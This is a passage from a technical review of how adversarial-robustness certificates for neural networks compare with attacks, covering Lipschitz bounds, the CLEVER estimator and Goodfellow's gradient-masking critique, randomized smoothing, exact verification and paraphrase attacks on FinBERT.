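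An attack can also fail because of how it enforces the budget. When Shirian and colleagues let an attack finish and only then clipped its perturbations to the budget, its success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower than when they enforced the budget at every step. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation when the attack can no longer adjust the rest to compensate.

These signs can reveal a bad attack, but their absence doesn't prove an attack is good. A search that misses a tenth of the adversarial examples at every budget may still give a smooth, rising curve.

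### What a test without violations supports

Suppose a tester attacks n randomly chosen inputs within their certified radii and finds no violation. If the attack could violate a share p of all such certificates, the chance of finding none in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n (because ln 20 ≈ 3), so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. That limit is about 3% for 100 inputs and 0.3% for 1,000.

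This conclusion applies only to violations that this attack would find, on inputs from the same source. An attack that fails at every distance would give the same result for a correct certificate and a false one. The count n should exclude inputs with a certified radius of zero, since they cannot produce a violation.

A large gap between the radii and the attack distances makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a programming error doubled the first radius in the example from 0.10 to 0.20. The shortest successful perturbation has length 0.25, so the attack wouldn't expose the error. One way to measure a test's sensitivity is to include certificates known to be false, as SoundnessBench does for verifiers with its hidden counterexamples.

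### Failure rates at eight budgets

Xu and Sivaranjani compared their local Lipschitz bounds with attacks in the same norm. They used two networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other with a penalty on its gradients. The table gives the share of MNIST test images on which each network failed under the PGD attack described above. The last column gives the number of points, out of the 20 with certificates, whose certified radius is at least as large as the budget. All 20 certificates are for the penalized network.

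| ℓ2 budget | Failure rate, normal training (%) | Failure rate, gradient penalty (%) | Certified points, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.65 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4.60 | 2.70 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 2.94 | 2.26 | 0 |
| 1/16 | 2.48 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 1/32 | 2.11 | 1.94 | 0 |
| 1/64 | 2.04 | 1.90 | 7 |
| 1/128 | 1.99 | 1.88 | 18 |
| 1/256 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 19 |

The penalized network has lower Lipschitz bounds and a lower failure rate at every budget, which Xu and Sivaranjani present as evidence that their bounds capture robustness. But all eight budgets compare the same two networks, so they are not independent confirmations. If the bounds were unrelated to robustness, the more robust network would still have the lower bounds half the time. Within each network, the Lipschitz bound and the failure rate also rise together as the budget grows, but this would happen for any network, because the true Lipschitz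 constant over a ball is at least as large as over any smaller ball inside it, and a larger budget permits more attacks.

The failure rates also seem to include images that the networks misclassify without any attack. The paper defines a failure as a prediction that changes under attack, so the rate should approach zero as the budget shrinks. But both networks' rates level off at just under 2%, which is consistent with their test accuracies of at least 98%. If ordinary errors explain the remaining 2%, the attack at 1/64 changed only about three more predictions out of 10,000 on the penalized network than the attack at 1/256 did.

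The experiment barely tests the certificates. The largest certified radius is 0.021, so at the five largest budgets a successful attack could lie outside every certified region. At the three smallest budgets, attacks on the certified points would properly test the certificates, but the paper reports only average failure rates. It describes the 20 points as random samples from the "valid input region" of the dataset, so it is unclear whether they are test images.

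A direct test would run several minimum-distance attacks on the 20 points and compare each result with that point's radius. Even if the attacks found no violation, 20 points would only limit the rate of detectable violations to about 14%. (The 3/n rule gives 15%, but it is slightly too high for such a small n.)

### ℓ2 certificates beside ℓ∞ attacks

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies language models that classify network traffic. The attacker controls 14 features in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 25 in HIKARI-2021. On CIC-IDS-2018, 91.4% of correctly classified inputs survived the attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and the paper compares this with a certified accuracy of 67.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. The two figures use different norms and are percentages of different totals, but the paper contains enough information to correct approximately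 for both differences.

To express both shares as percentages of all inputs, we can multiply the surviving share by the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, which was 79% on CIC-IDS-2018. This gives about 72%. In the ℓ2 norm, changes of up to 0.05 in each of 14 features can have a length of up to 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. At that radius the certified accuracy is 55.0%. The next table shows the same corrections for both datasets.

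| Dataset | Accuracy under attack, as reported (%) | As a share of all inputs (%) | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.05 (%) | Certified at the radius that covers the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 91.4 | about 72 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 98.4 | about 87 | 81.7 | 65.0 |

The corrected shares are in the required order, but this is weak evidence because the attack shows signs of failure. When the budget tripled to 0.15, the attack's success rate stayed at 8.6% on CIC-IDS-2018 and fell from 1.6% to zero on HIKARI-2021. The perturbations came from an attack on decision trees, so larger ones weren't necessarily more effective against a language model.

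The certificates also cannot cover the larger budget. That would require ℓ2 radii of 0.56 and 0.75, but with 200 votes and σ = 0.25, no certificate can exceed about 0.46. The attacks could still test individual certificates if someone measured the ℓ2 length of each perturbation, since many perturbations may be much shorter than the budget allows.

Dhar and colleagues also compare ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute the gap between the two at small perturbations to cautious certificates, and its growth at larger ones to the difference in norms. But the norms differ at every budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 permits an ℓ2 length of 0.55. Their largest listed ℓ2 radius, 2.0, covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.036, so the comparison can be valid only for attack budgets up to that size, less than half of the range they tested. On ImageNet,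 a budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 length of about 12, six times their largest listed radius.

In their results for skin-lesion images (the HAM10000 dataset), the certified and attacked shares can't be compared even after a conversion between norms, because the two tables start from different accuracies. Their network's accuracy at radius zero is 97.2% with the least noise and 88.2% with the most in the table of certificates, but its accuracy before any attack is 74.6% in the table of attacks. An older method in both tables has a similar discrepancy, which suggests that the tables use different test sets, tasks or measures of accuracy.

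Dhar and colleagues also found that their network's accuracy fell more slowly than that of other defences as they increased the number of attack steps to 100. They credit the network's internal randomness with disrupting long searches. But Athalye and colleagues overcame this kind of protection by averaging gradients over many random draws, and Dhar and colleagues note that such attacks have often broken randomized defences that lack certificates. The slower decline may therefore reflect noisy gradients rather than a shortage of adversarial examples.

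## Can an estimated bound be trusted as a bound?

Weng and colleagues present CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest nearby gradient, both as a way to compare networks and as an estimate of a lower bound on the adversarial distance. A number that rises and falls with the adversarial distance is enough to compare networks, even if it is always three times too high, but a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will fool the classifier requires a number that never exceeds that distance. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected to the second use, arguing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and that security guarantees require a lower bound.

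### The staircase objection

Goodfellow's counterexample takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds every input number up to the next multiple of 1/c before the network receives it:

**h(x) = ceil(cx)/c**

With c = 255, this only reduces the input to the precision of an ordinary 8-bit image, so the network works as before and is still vulnerable. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on a jump, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero. The network therefore appears to be constant, and CLEVER gives it the highest score the program allows, which is 5 in the published settings.

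The theorem behind CLEVER requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow ramp, which makes the constant finite but very large. The classifier in the previous section rounds x to the nearest tenth and computes 1.1 − 2x, so at x = 0.2 its margin is 0.7 and its adversarial distance is 0.35. If each jump becomes a ramp 0.001 wide, the classifier's score has a slope of size 200 on the ramps and zero elsewhere. The correct Lipschitz certificate is then 0.7/200 = 0.0035, which is valid but a hundred times smaller than the adversarial distance. The ramps cover 1% of the line, so a program that samples 100 points has a 37% chance of missing them all and returning the highest possible CLEVER score. For any fixed number of samples, narrow enough ramps make this almost certain.

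To make CLEVER fail on images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so across 512,000 sampled points, about 1.6 billion numbers all have to fall outside the ramps. To keep the chance of a hit below 1%, the ramps must cover less than about one part in 150 billion of each step. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration are a fifth as wide as the steps. They wouldn't make CLEVER fail on such an image, because about 600 numbers in every sampled image would fall on a ramp. The argument still holds for narrower ramps, and ordinary 8-bit rounding has no ramps at all.

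Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round every number, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. This rounding can hide the gradient of a sigmoid unit. For an input of 20, the sigmoid's output is within about two billionths of 1. Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed slope is then zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

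### The reply

In October 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores (logits) instead of its probabilities, so a saturated final layer cannot flatten the gradients. This solves the problem at the output, but sigmoid units inside the network can still saturate.

They also argued that CLEVER is likely to escape any region near the original image where a defence has flattened the gradients, because it samples gradients at many randomly perturbed images. The samples do escape such regions, but only because they are so far away. In 3,072 dimensions, less than a trillionth of a ball's volume lies within 99% of its radius, so points chosen uniformly from a ball of radius 5 are almost all between 4.95 and 5 away from the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed average ℓ2 distances of only about 0.15 to 2.1 on the original paper's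 CIFAR-10 networks, so the samples give little information about the slopes between the image and the decision boundary.

Wide sampling doesn't help when rounding turns the function into a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere. Weng and colleagues instead used a substitute gradient that ignores the rounding step, which Athalye and colleagues had developed for attacks. They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet, using 100 ImageNet images. One version of the network reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. The table gives average ℓ2 scores.

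| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

With the substitute gradient, the transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so neither made the network look more robust. Weng and colleagues concluded that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns, but the results do so only for a masking step that the user knows about and can replace. Weng and colleagues accept this condition because they intend CLEVER for designers with full access to the network. But Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows what is hiding the gradients may be able to correct for it, and the results don't address his objection to failures that the user doesn't notice.

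The substitute gradient also breaks the proof that connects the score to the adversarial distance. At x = 0.54, the rounding classifier rounds its input to 0.5 and has a margin of 0.1. The substitute slope has size 2, so the score is 0.1/2 = 0.05. But the predicted class changes at x = 0.55, only 0.01 away. The score is therefore five times the true distance, even though the slope is exactly right for the classifier without rounding.

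Weng and colleagues also introduced a second-order score, which combines the gradient at the image with a sampled estimate of the largest curvature. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the least likely class as target, the average first-order score was 0.057 and the average second-order score was 0.051. They take this as a sign that the scores agree, but on individual images the larger score exceeded the smaller by about 45% on average. Agreement would also be weak evidence that either score is a valid bound, because both rely on random points and could miss the same steep region.

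### Ranking well and bounding correctly

An estimate's correlation with the true adversarial distances and its validity as a lower bound need separate tests. Suppose three inputs have adversarial distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Estimates of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 have a correlation of 1 with those distances, but all are too large to be lower bounds. Estimates of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 would all be valid lower bounds, but they would rank the inputs in reverse.

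A real example comes from the original CLEVER experiments, which compared CLEVER with SLOPE, an older estimator that uses the slopes between pairs of sampled points instead of gradients. Weng and colleagues rejected SLOPE because its values were far above the distances at which attacks succeeded. The table gives mean ℓ2 values for random target classes, with SLOPE values shown before the program caps them at 5.

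| Dataset and network | Carlini–Wagner attack distance | CLEVER | SLOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 8.102 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 9.493 |
| MNIST, capped ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 4.806 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 4.279 |
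| CIFAR-10, capped ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 | 2.944 |

SLOPE's estimates are too high for all eight networks, but they rank the networks slightly better than CLEVER's do. Their rank correlation with the attack distance is 0.88, compared with 0.81 for CLEVER. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Much of this agreement arises because attacks need larger perturbations on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Within CIFAR-10, CLEVER ranks the four networks in the same order as the attack, but within MNIST its rank correlation with the attack is −0.6. Four networks are too few to settle how well CLEVER ranks them, but the MNIST result shows that a high correlation across datasets doesn't guarantee a good ranking within each one.

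Dividing the scores by a correction factor would not reliably turn them into bounds, because a factor chosen for one group of networks could fail on another. Across all eleven networks and three kinds of target, the ratio of the mean CLEVER score to the mean Carlini–Wagner distance ranged from 0.17 to 2.3.

### Multiplying every score by a constant

Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by the same positive number k does not change its predictions or adversarial distances. A measure of vulnerability that depends on k therefore also measures something other than vulnerability.

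The margin m and the length g of its gradient both grow by a factor of k, so m/g stays the same. CLEVER passes this test too, because every sampled gradient and the limit fitted to them also grow by k. The Fisher-information measure fails it. With two classes, its largest eigenvalue becomes

**k²g²·p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−km))**

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar approximation, e^(−m)·g², for inputs the network classifies with high confidence. As k increases, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than k² grows. The table extends the earlier comparison of k = 1 and k = 10 for the linear classifier 3x₁ − 4x₂ at the input (1, 0.5).

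| k | Margin | Gradient length | Margin ÷ gradient length | Largest Fisher eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |

The eigenvalue first doubles and then falls towards zero, although the classifier's decisions never change. It can also rank the more vulnerable of two classifiers as the less vulnerable one. A linear classifier with a margin of 10 and a gradient length of 100 has an adversarial distance of 0.1, half that of the classifier in the table. Its Fisher eigenvalue is about 0.45, so by this measure it is about a tenth as vulnerable as the classifier in the first row.

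Confidence may also explain an extreme value in Zhang and colleagues' results. The average inverse eigenvalue, which should be higher for more robust networks, was about 98,000 for VGG16 and 125 for ResNet18, although the Carlini–Wagner success rates on the two networks were much closer. In their approximation, the inverse eigenvalue contains the factor e^m, so a few very confident images could dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic that complements attacks. It measures how fast the probabilities change near an input, not how far away the decision boundary is.

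### Paraphrase attacks on a text classifier

An attacker can also change a text classifier's answer by rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) estimate how vulnerable to such attacks FinBERT is, a language model that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They measure the size of a rewording with a second model, Sentence-BERT, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers. The budget η limits how far a rewording may move this list.

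Close to a given sentence, they treat rewording as a continuous change and both models as linear. Three quantities follow from this linear model:

- λ* is the largest squared movement of FinBERT's internal representation per unit of squared movement in Sentence-BERT's.
- Σ is the same ratio when only movement towards or away from the nearest decision boundary counts.
- Z is the margin divided by √Σ, which is the smallest budget at which the linear model predicts a changed answer. It is a version of margin over gradient, with distances measured by Sentence-BERT.

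In theory Σ can never exceed λ*, since movement in one direction cannot exceed the largest movement in any direction. This held for all 190 sentences tested with one way of approximating rewordings and all 185 tested with another. But both quantities come from the same linear model, so a violation would only have revealed a calculation mistake. The result provides no evidence about what real paraphrases do to FinBERT.

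The linear model predicted that an attacker could change the answer on about 97% of sentences, but a search through real paraphrases succeeded on at most 39%. The researchers generated up to 40 paraphrases per sentence, with a median of 35. Part of the gap may come from the limited search, because success rose from 11% with four paraphrases per sentence to 31% with 25. The linear model also overpredicts. In a separate test, it was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03, but no real paraphrase was closer than about 0.25 to its original sentence. It also allows any weighted mixture of the paraphrases, which may not correspond to an actual sentence.

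For every sentence, the smallest distance at which a paraphrase changed the answer was above Z. This does not show that Z is a valid lower bound, because the researchers calculated Z from the same paraphrases. The linear model includes each paraphrase with its exact distance and its exact effect on the score, so none of them can cross the boundary used to calculate Z at a distance below Z, apart from a small numerical correction. A proper test would need paraphrases that were not used to calculate Z.

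Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend using Z to rank sentences, not to predict the exact distance. When we compare a sentence whose answer changed within the median budget with one whose answer did not, Z is lower for the first about 91% of the time. The rank correlation between Z and the smallest successful distance was 0.58. These figures also use the paraphrases used to calculate Z, so Z may rank sentences less well when an attacker uses new ones.

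### How to test a given estimate

One successful attack at a distance below the score refutes it. To confirm that a score is valid, a tester needs the exact adversarial distance, which a complete verifier can find on a small network.

A tester can also compare the estimated steepest slope with the exact one. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) presents LipMIP, a mixed-integer program that computes the exact slope for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. *LipBaB* (2021) extends exact calculation to every ℓp norm and describes CLEVER as a heuristic.

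An estimated slope can be too low even when the resulting score is below the true distance. For the margin 1 − t − 2t² from the first section, the steepest slope is 5 and the score is 0.2. If sampling found a steepest slope of only 2.5, the score would be 0.4. That is still below the true distance of 0.5, but only because the correct Lipschitz certificate was less than half the true distance. On a linear classifier, where the certificate equals the adversarial distance, underestimating the slope by half would double the score to twice the true distance, making it invalid as a lower bound. A tester should therefore check the slope as well as the score.

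These checks are feasible only for small networks, and success on a small network doesn't guarantee success on a large one. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* also proves that even approximating this constant is hard in general. So unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong, no fast sampling method can guarantee an accurate answer for every network.

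An estimate becomes a certificate when someone proves a limit on its error. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a condition for this in their continuous model of rewording. If the linear model's predicted score is off by at most r for every change within budget η, and η√Σ is less than the margin minus r, then no such change can alter the answer. Their experiment measured the error only in the linear model's worst-case direction. A certificate would need a proof that the error is at most r in every direction, and it would still cover real paraphrases only if the continuous model included them.

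## Is the gap between certificates and attacks due to loose bounds or weak attacks?

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack consists of correctly classified inputs that have no certificate but survive every attack tried. Each is either safe or vulnerable, and on small networks a complete verifier can determine which.

### How far attacks overshoot the exact distance

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the size of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with the true minimum. They used a fully connected network with 72 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) with 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. For each of ten images, they ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong digits, and used bisection with the Reluplex verifier to find the minimum distance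 to within 0.001. The table covers only the searches that finished.

| Training and norm | Finished, out of 90 | Mean attack distance | Mean exact distance | Average reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6 |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3 |

In ℓ∞ the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but some results were much worse. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's, so the attack's perturbation was sometimes almost twice as long as necessary. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a poor local minimum. A small initial step towards the exact solution corrected this, but random initial steps helped little, so random restarts may not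 expose such failures.

The unfinished searches also limit the result. On the ordinary network, the mean ℓ∞ attack distance was 0.042 for the finished searches but 0.063 for all 90, so the comparison mostly covers inputs close to the decision boundary.

The attack still gave a good estimate of the benefit of adversarial training. In the 35 cases where the ℓ∞ search finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack distances alone give a factor of 4.3.

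Certificates for similar networks were much further from the exact distances. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for 100 MNIST images on small networks with ordinary training. In ℓ∞, the best certified radii from earlier methods averaged less than half that distance.

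### Dividing the gap with exact answers

Tjeng and colleagues also determined the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST networks by finding either a proof or a counterexample for every test image. This lets us separate the part of the earlier gap due to loose bounds from the part due to weak attacks. The convolutional networks in the table have 4,804 ReLUs each, and a separate one was trained for each budget using certified training. The fully connected network has 400 ReLUs and was adversarially trained.

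| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Earlier certified accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Share of gap from missed perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 84.59 | 90.26 | 90.97 | 11 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.18 | 95.62 | 95.89 | 16 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 82.50 | 89.32 | 90.46 | 14 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 64.97 | 74.21 | 77.30 | 25 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 37.51 | 51.02 | 60.78 | 42 |

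Loose bounds account for most of the gap in every row, even though training had optimized the convolutional networks for those bounds. Weak attacks matter more at larger budgets than at smaller ones. At a budget of 0.4, PGD overstates robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

PGD mostly misses adversarial examples whose distance is just below the budget ε. It starts at a random point in the permitted region and succeeds only if the gradients lead from there to an adversarial example. When the nearest one is close to the edge of the region, few starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable images by the exact distance to their nearest adversarial example. PGD with one random start almost always succeeded at short distances, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. They point out that a network could therefore appear robust if training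 moved many adversarial examples to just inside the budget. One way to look for such examples is to attack with a slightly larger budget and then try to shorten the successful perturbations.

Exact verification also narrowed the interval on a much larger network, a residual CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. For perturbations of up to 8/255, earlier certificates and PGD had put its robust accuracy between 21.48% and 23.48%. The new limits were 22.40% and 22.71%, and the verifier timed out on the other 0.31% of images. The network is not very useful, though, since it classifies only 27% of unperturbed images correctly.

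### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Much of the looseness comes from treating neurons one at a time. When a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, the tightest convex region around its graph is a triangle, bounded above by the line joining the graph's endpoints and below by the ReLU itself. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that a large family of fast verifiers cannot prove a better bound than the lowest score these triangles allow. This limit also applies to methods that solve the dual problem, which replaces the constraints with multipliers.

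The score 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), from the section on verification, is an example. Its true minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0.1, but its minimum under the triangle relaxation is −0.15, so no method in this family can prove the input safe.

To find out how much this limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved the best single-neuron relaxation exactly. Their experiments took more than 22 processor-years in total. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The mixed-integer verifier had a one-hour time limit, so it gives a range for robust accuracy where it did not finish.

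| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Certified, fast relaxation (%) | Certified, best single-neuron relaxation (%) | Robust accuracy, mixed-integer verifier (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33–79.57 | 79.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63–83.75 | 84.14 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 86.61 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 33.15 | 39.83 | 40.15 | 42.71 |

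For the adversarially trained network, the gap between the fast relaxation and PGD is 55.5 points. The best single-neuron relaxation closes 9.8 of these. The mixed-integer verifier closes another 27.2 by proving images safe that no single-neuron relaxation of this kind can verify. Loose bounds therefore explain at least two thirds of the gap. Perturbations that PGD missed explain at least 0.4 points, and the remaining 18.1 are undecided.

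The limit matters much less for networks trained to suit the relaxation. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the best relaxation comes within 0.3 points of the exact answer for the certified-trained network, while PGD is off by 2.6 points because it misses some adversarial examples.

Verifiers can pass this limit in several ways. With branch and bound, a single split is enough for the example above.

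A verifier can also add constraints that link several neurons. In the example, the two neurons' inputs always differ by 0.5, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5. The score equals 0.6 minus this difference in outputs, plus ReLU(x − 0.5), which is never negative. The score is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the exact minimum.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit with a tighter relaxation that still treats each neuron separately. The triangle uses only the range of a neuron's total input, so it discards information about the individual inputs. Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The total input z lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the triangle's upper line is (z + 1.5)/4. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this line allows an output of 0.25, although the neuron outputs zero. The upper bound 0.5·x₂ also holds for all permitted inputs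 and equals zero at that point. A fast verifier based on such bounds outperformed the strongest verifier possible under the triangle limit.

### The gap on certifiable networks

Better verification has almost closed the gap for some certified-trained networks. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the section on verification, timeouts left robust accuracy uncertain by about 1.3 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but by 6.6 to 14.3 points at 2/255.

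Lipschitz certificates leave a gap wherever the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measured this gap on networks that assign a class to every pixel. Their ℓ2 certificate limits how many pixels' predicted classes one perturbation of size at most ε can change. The limit is the largest number of pixels whose squared certified radii, added from the smallest up, total no more than ε². With radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12 and a budget ε of 0.05, at most two pixels can change class, because the two smallest squared radii already use the whole budget (0.03² + 0.04² = 0.05²).

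Massena and colleagues ran three attacks on 500 photographs of pets and kept the most damaging result for each. The gap between certified pixel accuracy and pixel accuracy under attack widened as ε grew. They give three reasons:

- Their bounds are tight at small budgets, but larger budgets need networks that are more robust and less accurate.
- The certificate allows any combination of changes to the pixels' scores within a total limit, and as the budget grows, real perturbations can produce fewer of these combinations.
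- The attacks may miss the worst perturbation.

The experiment does not separate the effect of loose bounds from that of weak attacks. The gap also inevitably widens somewhat as ε grows, because it starts at zero: at ε = 0, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both equal ordinary accuracy.

With smoothed classifiers, part of the gap can come from taking votes over too few noisy copies of each image. On street scenes, Massena and colleagues certified 83.13% of pixels at a radius of 0.1 with 80 copies per image, but 84.84% at the larger radius of 0.17 with 120 copies. A fixed classifier cannot have more robust pixels at a larger radius. If both runs used the same network, as their equal noise levels suggest, then on average at least 1.7% of pixels were robust at 0.1 but not certified. Each figure covers only 100 images.

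Zhang and Frank compared certified radii with PGD on a smoothed network that predicts the rotation of handwritten digits. Each certificate guarantees that the prediction moves by at most 10 degrees, and PGD searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that moved it further. The mean certified radius was 0.146 and the mean radius found by PGD was 0.504. The ratio of the PGD radius to the certified radius, averaged over images, was 3.41.

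These averages cover 82 of the 100 images tested. Zhang and Frank excluded the other 18 because PGD found no violation up to its search limit of 5.0. The mean certified radius for all 100 images was 0.156 in what appears to be the same test, which implies a mean of about 0.20 for the excluded images. Their ratios would then average at least 25, and including them would raise the overall average to at least 7. But the search limit is about ten times the distance at which PGD usually succeeded, so PGD may have missed violations within that limit on these images.

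On two of the 82 images, PGD found a violation inside the certified radius, in one case at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute both violations to sampling error, since their certificates hold only with a stated probability. But the certificates are typically so conservative that a small sampling error would not produce a visible violation, so both cases need to be rechecked with fresh noise.

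### Certifiable networks and adversarially trained ones

The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack is often much higher than the certified accuracy of certifiable networks at the same perturbation budget. Brau and colleagues stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it, and a linear classifier with small margins is easy to certify but not robust.

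Comparing one network's accuracy under attack with another's certified accuracy combines three differences. For an adversarially trained network A and a certifiable network B, the total is the sum of:

1. A's accuracy under attack minus A's robust accuracy, which comes from missed perturbations.
2. A's robust accuracy minus B's robust accuracy, which is the real difference between the networks and includes any robustness lost by making B certifiable.
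3. B's robust accuracy minus B's certified accuracy, which comes from loose bounds.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, from the section on data geometry, has 47.0% accuracy under attack. The best certified-trained network in the section on verification has 35.5% certified accuracy, about 11.5 points lower. The certified-trained network's robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, so loose bounds explain at most 1.3 points of the gap. At least 10.2 points must come from attacks that missed adversarial perturbations on Madry's network or from a real difference in robustness between the two networks. Nobody can say how much comes from each without a useful certificate for Madry's network.

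The two networks plausibly differ in actual robustness, because certified training has lowered ordinary accuracy so much. The certified-trained network classifies 57% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 87% for Madry's. Tighter verification cannot raise its certified accuracy above 57%, since robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy.

Smaller MNIST networks allow a closer comparison. The table uses results from Tjeng et al. for the convolutional pair and from Salman et al. for the fully connected pair, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

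| Architecture | Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 99.04 | 92.79–95.79 | 95.90 |
| Convolutional | Certified | 98.11 | 95.62 | 95.89 |
| Fully connected | Adversarial | 96.67 | 65.63–83.75 | 84.14 |
| Fully connected | Certified | 95.91 | 85.55 | 86.61 |

The two convolutional networks do equally well under PGD. The adversarially trained one has a lower certified accuracy, but its robust accuracy could be slightly higher or almost three points lower than the other's. It took an average of 136 seconds per image to verify, compared with 3.5 seconds for the other network, because it had 546 undecided ReLUs per image instead of 121.

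In the fully connected pair, the certified-trained network is certainly more robust, because its robust accuracy of 85.55% exceeds the highest possible value for the adversarially trained network. Its ordinary accuracy, however, was 0.8 points lower.

Tjeng and colleagues also made an existing network easier to verify without retraining it. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, they set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, then scaled up the rest. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 95.82% to 95.78%, but certified accuracy at 0.1 rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The share of timeouts fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, and most of the newly decided images were safe. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights reduced timeouts to 0.8%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 95.07% and certified accuracy to 81.24%.

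## Do proved bounds survive the software and arithmetic that compute them?

The comparisons in the previous section assume that every certificate is valid. But the theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, and computers round the results of arithmetic. Most networks run in float32, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Float32 can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

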